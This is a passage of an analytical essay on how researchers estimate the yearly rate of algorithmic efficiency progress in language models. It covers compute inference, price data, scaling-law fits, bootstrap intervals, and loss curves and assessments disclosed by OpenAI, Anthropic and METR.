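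The method assumes that a model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve, but estimates of progress are meant to measure changes in efficiency. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gives 4.6 × 10^24. If the difference reflects better training methods, the inferred figure would hide a 4.6x gain in efficiency.

An inefficient model can look more efficient than it is. The inferred compute for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the 6.6 × 10^25 estimated for GPT-5, yet Epoch AI later argued that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The average error in tests was a factor of 2.2. That may be accurate enough to check whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, but it's better to leave these figures out of estimates of algorithmic progress.

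### What a mostly open sample measures

Excluding models without a compute figure leaves open-weight models and a few closed ones. Comparing models in this sample at a fixed performance level mainly measures how quickly open developers catch up with those few closed models.

Those closed models may not be typical. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

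A single missing model can greatly change the estimated rate. Scher's line at level 45, which gave the rate of 30,000x per year, starts with Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 probably reached that level about two months earlier. Ho speculatively estimates o1's compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of Grok 3's. If the line started with o1, it would fall by about 30x in nearly nine months, or about 100x per year.

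### Which way the omission biases the rate

Even if closed companies have better methods, open models give the wrong rate of progress for closed ones only if the size of that advantage changes. For example, if open developers always need 4x as much compute as closed ones for the same capability, both groups improve equally fast.

Suppose closed developers' algorithmic efficiency improves by 6x per year. If their efficiency lead over open models grows from 2x to 4x over two years, open models improve by 4.2x per year, but if the lead shrinks from 4x to 2x over the same period, they improve by 8.5x per year.

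The ratio could grow because companies keep their best methods secret. The richest companies also have more compute for experiments, and Ho doubts that poorer rivals find new methods faster. He notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

The ratio could shrink because open developers learn from closed ones, partly through published ideas and partly through distillation. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Ho's figure for o1. But Ho assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI had inferred from benchmark scores, so the tenfold difference is uncertain. Closed companies also learn from what open developers publish.

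Ho considers distillation the more convincing explanation. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH. For broad capabilities, Ho tentatively guesses that the reduction is several-fold but less than tenfold. Small distilled models also score much lower than the original. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scores 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scores 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scores 33.8%.

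The newsletter Interconnects argues that people overstate the role of distillation. It says leading US companies pay huge sums for new reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks, and followers later buy them for much less. Like distillation, this would help open developers catch up by using work the leaders paid for.

Distillation inflates the estimated yearly rate of progress only if its compute savings grow over the sample period. If those savings went from nothing to 4x over two years, they would double the estimate, so a true rate of 3x per year would look like 6x. If distillation saved 4x throughout, it would not affect the estimated rate.

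The evidence on how the ratio has changed is weak. Ho finds that open models have trailed closed ones by a roughly constant time, while the gap in training compute has grown. If both findings are right, open developers' efficiency has improved faster, and a sample of open models would overstate progress at the closed companies. But the estimate of the compute gap depends on the few closed models with compute figures, including the two Groks.

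Estimates based on benchmark scores still seem somewhat more likely to overstate progress, because developers have probably come to rely more on distillation. This is a problem only for estimates of how fast the leaders' own methods improve, not for estimates of catch-up progress.

### Using prices instead

Companies that hide their training compute still publish their prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate algorithmic progress in running models. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then fitted

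ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) + c × year

The cost of reaching a fixed score then falls each year to e^(−c) times its previous value. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8x | 7.0x |
| Only those no earlier model beat on both score and cost | 5.3x | 11.7x |
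| The same filter, open-weight only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| The same, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| All open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 0.85x | 1.9x |

The headline figure of 5x to 10x per year comes from the second row, and the estimate of about 3x for algorithmic progress from the fourth.

The filter drops any model that an earlier one beats on both score and cost. This makes sense when studying what buyers pay, because they have little reason to choose such a model. But it also removes models that would count against progress. Without the filter, the open-weight rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85x (90% interval 0.43x to 1.7x), which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the dropped models were aiming for other qualities, such as speed.

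Gundlach and colleagues restrict the sample to open-weight models. Anyone can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore attribute the faster price declines of closed models partly to shrinking profit margins. But faster secret progress at closed companies would have the same effect on prices, so excluding closed models may also exclude some of the progress that outsiders can't observe.

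To adjust for cheaper hardware, they multiply the rates by 0.7, assuming that the hardware cost of a given performance falls by 30% per year. The title of their source instead gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 to reflect that would give about 3.5x and 3.6x, which is close to their results. A more serious concern is that hosting companies can also cut costs by keeping their chips busier, which lowers prices without reducing the number of operations.

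Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware. If that is the total over two years, the gain is about 1.8x per year, which doesn't support a rate of 3x per year.

Even a perfect estimate from prices would not show how fast training is becoming more efficient. The compute needed to run a model grows with its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes, while training compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. If developers keep the ratio of data to parameters fixed, a method that shrinks a model to a third of its size at the same capability cuts running compute per token to a third, but training compute to a ninth.

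Developers can also make a smaller model match a larger one by training it for longer. If a model half the size needs six times as much text to reach the same score, it costs half as much per token to run but takes three times as much compute to train, with no improvement in method. A 3x yearly fall in running costs is therefore compatible with no progress in training, or with progress much faster than 3x per year.

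### Setting limits on the missing compute

Another option is to estimate the most compute a company could have used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, training runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. A nine-month run on all those chips at 40% utilisation would have used 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is a generous upper limit for o3, released in April 2025.

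The true figure was probably much lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. A tenth of the upper limit would be 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more plausible but not a strict limit, because the 10% measures spending rather than operations and OpenAI may have divided its compute differently for o3.

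We can turn these figures into rates by comparing o3 with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than o3 on the ECI, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Assumption about o3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving by Kimi K2.5 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 10^25 threshold that Epoch AI thinks it passed | 10^25 | 1.7x | 2.0x |
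| The same as Ho's figure for o1 | 4 × 10^25 | 6.9x | 12x |
| A tenth of the chip limit | 3.6 × 10^26 | 62x | 190x |
| The full chip limit | 3.6 × 10^27 | 620x | 3,700x |

This range is too wide to be of much use, mainly because the models came out less than ten months apart. The gap is so short that even the choice of date matters. Counting from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, would lower the 12x to about 6x. If the models had come out three years apart, the same 360-fold uncertainty about the first model's compute would make the annual factor uncertain by only about 7-fold.

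Spending can provide a similar limit for newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of the price range Denain and Wu use, that would buy about 10^28 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. Any training run that quarter had to share that compute with experiments and serving customers.

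With a larger sample, a researcher can report the rate for models with known compute, then add the missing models and recalculate the rate under several stated assumptions about their compute. Those assumptions should include cases where the missing figures are all high or all low, because closed companies may share an advantage in methods. Varying each model's compute independently would let many of the errors cancel out and make the range of estimates too narrow.

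## Fitting a model and stating an interval

After collecting models, scores and compute figures, a researcher has to choose an equation, fit it and say how far off the result might be. The 2024 language-model study gives enough detail to follow each step.

### From coefficients to a yearly rate

Ho and colleagues started from the 2022 scaling law, dropped the irreducible loss and let both remaining terms shrink over time:

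L = A × e^(−α_year × t) / N^α + B × e^(−β_year × t) / D^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A and B have separate values for each of the three text benchmarks, while the other coefficients are the same for all three.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| α | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| β_year | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
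| β | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |

After a year of progress, a developer can shrink the model by a factor of e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, without changing the first term, and cut the training text by a factor of e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.5, without changing the second. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for the same loss falls by a factor of about 2.6.

In log units, the rate is 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or 0.96 per year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 0.96, or about 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs because it is the median of many refits. By a more elaborate calculation, progress takes 8.6 months to lower the loss as much as doubling the compute would.

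The refits come from a bootstrap, in which the researcher draws models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original, then fits the equation again. Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, and the middle 95% of doubling times ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x per year. With only 100 refits, each end of that interval is rough because it depends on the two or three most extreme results.

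### Why the interval is lopsided

Most of the rate's size comes from dividing β_year by β, and β is small and uncertain. In the next table, β_year stays at 0.036 and only β changes.

| β | β_year/β | Annual factor from data alone | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1.8x | 13.9 |
| 0.04 | 0.9 | 2.5x | 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 6.0x | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 37x | 2.3 |

Raising β from 0.04 to 0.06 lowers the annual factor slightly, but lowering β to 0.02 more than doubles it. This is because the calculation divides by β, so the same change in β has a larger effect when β is small. Converting log units to an annual factor widens the difference further. The asymmetry doesn't appear in doubling times, which are proportional to β.

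In practice the interval is wider still, because β_year tends to come out too high when β comes out too low.

### What the date coefficients show together

The intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero, so neither coefficient is statistically significant by itself. They are still informative together, because when one comes out high in a refit, the other tends to come out low, and the overall rate stays positive. Models gained parameters and data over the same years, so the fit can show that newer models do better than their size predicts, but not whether they use parameters or data more efficiently.

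Other versions of the fit divide the total quite differently. The first three columns of numbers are log rates calculated from the published coefficients.

| Fit | From parameters | From data | Total | Published median and interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main preprint fit | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| With an irreducible loss | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) |
| Allowing for correlation within papers | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) |
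| Conference version | −0.01 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3, a 90% interval) |

The share of progress attributed to parameters ranges from nothing to 40%, while the estimate of total progress changes much less. Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to parameters. The study is therefore poor evidence that progress came mainly from better use of data, although its main coefficients seem to support that conclusion.

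### Ninety specifications

Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that keeps coefficients small, making 90 specifications. They compared these using leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each specification to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The table gives the lowest average squared error for some of the 15 forms and for two others they tested for comparison.

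| Form of the equation | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Progress in the use of both parameters and data (chosen) | 0.0486 |
| Progress only in the use of data | 0.0487 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.0493 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
| No progress (comparison) | 0.0631 |
| Total compute in place of parameters and data (comparison) | 0.7205 |

Fourteen of the 15 forms had errors between 0.0485 and 0.0537. Leaving out progress altogether raised the error by about 30%, so the date clearly helps to predict a model's loss, though it also reflects anything else that changed over the years, such as longer contexts. But the test can hardly distinguish between two opposite accounts of where the progress came from. Good predictions also don't guarantee the right rate, since an equation can predict losses well even if it overstates or understates how much compute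 contributed.

Ho and colleagues left out the compute-only form, which gave doubling times of 1 to 5 months, because it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to one with 10^12 of each. That seems a fair reason, but this flaw probably doesn't explain the form's error of 0.72. The chosen form explains about 91% of the variation in loss, which implies that predicting the average loss for every model would give an error of only about 0.54. The fitting itself may have gone wrong. It would be useful to know whether it did, because later studies relate benchmark scores to total compute alone.

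Because many forms predict almost equally well, it makes sense to pool their refits. The preprint pooled refits of the ten best forms, and the conference version used a larger set.

| Version and fit | Median (months) | Interval (months) | Interval as annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, chosen form | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Preprint, ten best pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 1.6x to 256x |
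| Conference, chosen form | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.1x to 12x |
| Conference, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 1.4x to 133x |

The preprint gives 95% intervals. The conference version gives a 90% interval for the chosen form, but Ho and colleagues label the pooled interval 95% in the main text and 90% in an appendix.

In their conference abstract, Ho and colleagues round the range in the last row to 2–22 months, which gives the 1.5x to 64x per year mentioned earlier. Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 lowers the top of the range from 133x to 64x.

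The table suggests that the range widened mainly because the conference version's headline interval covers many forms, while the preprint's covered only the chosen form. The preprint's pooled interval already reached 256x. Ho attributes the wider range to updated data, which did raise the chosen form's result from 2.7x to 3.9x per year, though the headline estimate stayed at about 8 months.

The lower bounds of the four intervals range from 1.4x to 2.1x per year, and the upper bounds from 6x to 256x. The upper bounds depend on refits with tiny exponents, and the largest can't be right as average rates over the whole period. At 64x per year for nine years, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 2 × 10^16. A developer in 2023 could then use about 20 arithmetic operations to match a 2014 model that took 4 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Ho and colleagues also say there is reason to be sceptical of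 the fastest values.

### When a doubling time can be negative

The preprint's 95% interval for the doubling time of models other than Transformers runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. This interval excludes the possibility of no progress, which would mean an infinite doubling time. It does include zero, but a doubling time of zero would mean infinitely fast progress.

The trouble is that doubling times put the refits in the wrong order. Suppose a bootstrap gives five refits:

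| Log rate per year | Annual factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82x | −41.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1x | 83.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 16.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.5x | 9.2 |
| 1.3 | 3.7x | 6.4 |

The median log rate is 0.5, which corresponds to a doubling time of 16.6 months. If we sort by doubling time instead, the refit with falling efficiency moves next to the fastest one because its doubling time is negative. This lowers the median to 9.2 months, which makes progress look faster.

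The two refits closest to no progress also have the most extreme doubling times, so keeping only the middle of the distribution drops them first. The endpoints of the published interval, −30.6 and 34.8 months, are rates of −0.27 and 0.24 per year in log units. The interval leaves out the refits between those two rates, where efficiency changed least. We can infer that efficiency fell in more than 2.5% of refits, so Ho and colleagues are right that the result isn't statistically significant, but the interval doesn't show how low or high the rate could be.

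The conference version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the same group. In 90% of those refits, efficiency either grew by more than 2.8x per year or at least halved every year, so this interval only looks more precise.

### A simpler equation with a similar weakness

The equation in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, capability = k × log(training compute) + b, gives wide intervals for much the same reason. The table shows their results for each of the three Llama families, with b measured among the most capable models at each date.

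| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The central estimate of 6x per year comes from averaging the three values of k. Averaging the three log rates instead would give about 8x. Including distilled models added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and lowered the central estimate to about 5x.

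As in the 2024 equation, a low slope k raises the estimate in two ways, because b then rises faster and the calculation divides that rise by a smaller number.

The intervals within each family don't include the error in k, a slope based on four models. Dividing the limits for b by k and converting to annual factors gives roughly the published limits. The range across families, 1x to 50x, reflects some of the error in k.

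The differences between their other methods also come mainly from k. In the ordinary regression that gave 20x per year, b rose by 0.37 per year, which implies a k of about 0.12, as low as the Llama 3.1 value. The rates of 2.7x and 3.5x use a k of 0.22, estimated from all models without the date. Leaving out the date probably makes k too high, while including it may make k too low because of errors in recorded compute. The true rate may well lie between the rates these two approaches give, unless another bias outweighs both.

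### What published intervals cover

Three kinds of uncertainty affect these estimates. Sampling error is how much the result would change with a different set of models of the same kind. Specification uncertainty is how much it would change with another reasonable equation or way of fitting it. Shared bias is an error that affects the whole dataset or every equation in the comparison, so resampling the models or switching equations doesn't reveal it.

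| Published interval | Sampling error | Specification | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, chosen form | Yes | No | No |
| 2024 study, pooled forms | Yes | Partly | No |
| 2025 paper, one family | Partly, since k is fixed | No | No |
| 2025 paper, range across families | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2025 paper, regression | Yes | No | No |
| Scher's and Ho's personal ranges | By judgement | By judgement | By judgement |

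The pooled interval covers only part of the specification uncertainty, because all its equations share some assumptions. For example, they are all subject to the selection bias Whitfill describes.

Intervals also don't account for mistakes in the analysis. The code for the 2024 study was public, which allowed an outsider, Whitfill, to find an error in it. Ho says the error didn't change the numbers very much.

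Quadrupling the number of independent models would roughly halve the sampling error but leave any bias unchanged, so a large dataset can give a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

### Why agreement between studies is weak evidence

Several studies take their training compute figures from Epoch AI, and studies can also share benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues built their price dataset from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis data, and Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses data from the same two organisations. If developers tuned their models to the benchmarks, both studies could overstate progress.

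Suppose four studies each have a typical error of 3x. If their errors are independent, the average of their log rates has a typical error of about 1.7x. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average still has a typical error of about 2.6x. The studies would also agree more closely with one another when their errors are correlated, even though their average would be less accurate.

The problem is greater when the analyses share a dataset. Ho and colleagues say that their regression probably has some merit because its result is broadly similar to those of their main method and fixed-level comparisons. But all three methods use the same compute figures and capability scores, so their agreement can't reveal errors in either.

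Researchers' expectations can also make estimates agree. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which was well above the central estimates in earlier work, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. If other researchers drop results like that, new studies will tend to agree with old ones whatever the true rate is.

Agreement is more convincing between methods that are likely to fail in different ways, such as controlled experiments and fits to published models.

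### A procedure for reporting a rate

The first step is to calculate the log rate for each refit. The researcher then takes the median and interval of those rates, and only after that converts the results to annual factors. It also helps to report the share of refits in which efficiency fell. If that share isn't close to zero, doubling times are best left out.

The bootstrap should draw whole papers instead of single models. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.45 within papers, so 14 models from one paper estimate an average only about as precisely as two independent models would. Each refit should re-estimate every coefficient, including slopes such as k, and there should be thousands of refits so that the ends of the interval are stable.

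The researcher should show the result and prediction error for every reasonable specification, and list the rejected ones, with reasons. Choosing the specifications before seeing the rates they give makes it harder to favour an expected answer. A pooled interval can accompany these results but shouldn't replace them, because a few unstable specifications can produce its whole upper end. Cross-validation should leave out whole papers, because a model is easier to predict when other models from the same paper remain in the data.

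The last step is to add an explicit allowance for bias. Suppose the researcher thinks selection could make the fitted effect of compute 20% too low or too high, and that budgets grew 4x per year. The earlier bias formula then widens the preprint's range from 1.8x–6.3x to 1.2x–12x.

This wider range is not a 95% interval, because it combines the worst bias in each direction with the ends of the sampling interval. A researcher who wants an interval with a stated probability can choose a distribution for the bias, correct the rate from each refit using a value drawn from that distribution, and take the interval of the corrected rates. The distribution will be partly a guess, but if the researcher publishes the refits, readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

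## Comparing public estimates with what AI companies report

AI companies know how much compute they used, and they can test an old training recipe against a new one at sizes that outsiders can't afford. Their own figures for algorithmic progress should therefore be better than any public estimate. But the companies have released very few of these figures, usually without the supporting data.

### The rates insiders have stated

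The best-known figure comes from a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year". Amodei describes progress as a stream of "compute multipliers". Most are small (about 1.2x), some are medium (about 2x), and occasionally one is very large (about 10x). Four small multipliers and one medium one in a year would give 4.1x.

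Amodei gives no data for the 4x estimate, which starts from a figure of 1.68x per year in a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. That figure matches the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers. Amodei adjusts it upwards because progress has probably sped up and because the older figure doesn't take "efficiency and hardware" into account.

So the 4x may include some of the gain from better chips. If cheaper hardware contributes 1.3x per year, removing it leaves about 3.1x. Byrnes gives an example of a gain that could be counted either way. A company buys chips that process low-precision numbers efficiently, and its staff adapt the training method to use them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. The company might count this as algorithmic progress, while an outsider would attribute it to the chips.

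Either way, Amodei's guess of 4x is well within the intervals of most recent public estimates, so the company and public figures don't meaningfully differ. The match isn't strong confirmation, partly because Amodei links to another estimate, so his guess may not be independent of public research.

Companies have occasionally given information about compute instead. In a note that Willison (2025) posted in March, a writer says Anthropic told them that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost some tens of millions of dollars. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 3 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips. This estimate is rough, but better than inferring the compute from benchmark scores.

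### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pre-training loss of their models over several years. OpenAI's curve appeared on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss, which they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

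OpenAI measures loss on internal source code that it keeps out of training. Kaplan compared some of these losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | not given |
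| GPT-4 | 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | not given |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because reinforcement learning comes after the training stage that loss measures. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have about the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

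A loss-based estimate can therefore differ enormously from one based on benchmarks, even for the same company and years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best public capability scores to April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch. (A flat loss can also hide progress. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss again with a fraction of the compute, its methods improved.)

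Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good base-model loss, scores on the public ECI rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the improvement (35% to 75%) doesn't appear in the loss. This share may be different for closed models.

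### Turning a fall in loss into a rate

Converting the fall from 0.904 to 0.76 into effective compute requires the scaling law for OpenAI's test. The table shows how much effective compute would have had to grow to produce this fall, assuming that the loss above a floor E follows a power law in effective compute with exponent p.

| Floor E | Growth if p is 0.10 | Growth if p is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
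| 0 | 5.7x | 3.2x |
| 0.4 | 29x | 9.4x |
| 0.6 | 610x | 72x |

The curve alone gives no usable rate, because the next step is to divide by the growth in actual training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. If compute grew tenfold, the gain from better methods could be anything up to 61x, and in three of the six cases methods would have got worse.

There is also some doubt about its shape. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could make GPT-4o look worse than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, but Ivanov's result was nearly the same for code, web text and other data,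 which weakens that objection. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, which seems reasonable for a change as large as the one in 2026.

Anthropic measures loss on its own codebase, so its loss levels aren't comparable with OpenAI's. According to oaoage, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. But two companies could improve equally fast and publish slopes that differ by a factor of two, because the slope also depends on how far the loss starts above its floor. With p at 0.15, tenfold growth in effective compute cuts the loss by 0.12 if the part above the floor starts at 0.4, but by only 0.06 if it starts at 0.2.

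机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher AECI score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Public datasets of released models leave out this progress.

### Anthropic's statement about training compute

At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training.

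This is useful because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, is already 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If some 2026 models did better with at most 1.5x as much compute, larger final training runs can't explain much of the improvement. That fits Ho's observation that capabilities had improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

But the statement gives only an upper limit, and it doesn't name the models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, and now thinks that guess was probably several times too high. From the loss curves, Nesov also infers that new pre-training methods in 2026 gave roughly a 3x gain in effective compute. This is an informed guess, since nobody outside the company knows how large the runs were.

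Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have trained one Opus model partly by distillation from the larger Mythos. If so, the Opus model's total would leave out the compute used to train Mythos. It is also unclear whether the totals include earlier training when a new model is made by training an old one further.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.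 Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. The published evidence is mainly the AECI, which has grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

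METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If that is right, the rate at which methods improve must have more than doubled, because the growth rates of training compute and methods add in log units, so if only one speeds up, it must account for the whole increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the rise in the rate of methods improvement at roughly 2.5x to 3x.

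These speedups apply to log rates, so if methods had been improving by 3x per year, twice as fast means 9x per year, not 6x. The next table shows what METR's figures would mean if training compute grows 4x per year throughout, methods used to improve by 3x per year, and capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

| Speedup in capability | Growth in effective compute per year | Annual factor from better methods |
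|---|---|---|
| None | 12x | 3x |
| 1.3x | 25x | 6.3x |
| 1.4x | 32x | 8.1x |
| 1.9x | 112x | 28x |
| 3x | 1,728x | 432x |

Including other developers' models lowers the result from 28x to 8x. The top figure, 432x, is hard to believe. The last assumption is probably the weakest, because AECI scores can rise through reinforcement learning or preparation for similar tests without a matching fall in the compute needed for other abilities. If the 28x row is right, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2025 should have needed only about 4 × 10^24 a year later, which someone could check.

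Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, but it says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own statement, because people with no stake in the answer saw the data.

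### Whether research compute explains the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that this doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute.

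Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies its research compute by K, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. When progress doubles, labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the speedup, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Without extra compute, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

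The split depends on each unit of research compute costing the same however much the company uses. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since the company would have to buy extra chips or take them away from training and customers. But the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5x with every doubling of research compute to bring AI's share back to 80%.

What counts as "due to AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made it more useful, one could fairly credit AI with both parts. None of this changes the measured rate of progress, but it does change what we should expect to happen to that rate if research compute stopped growing. Knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute grew would help settle the dispute.

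### Staff surveys

Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

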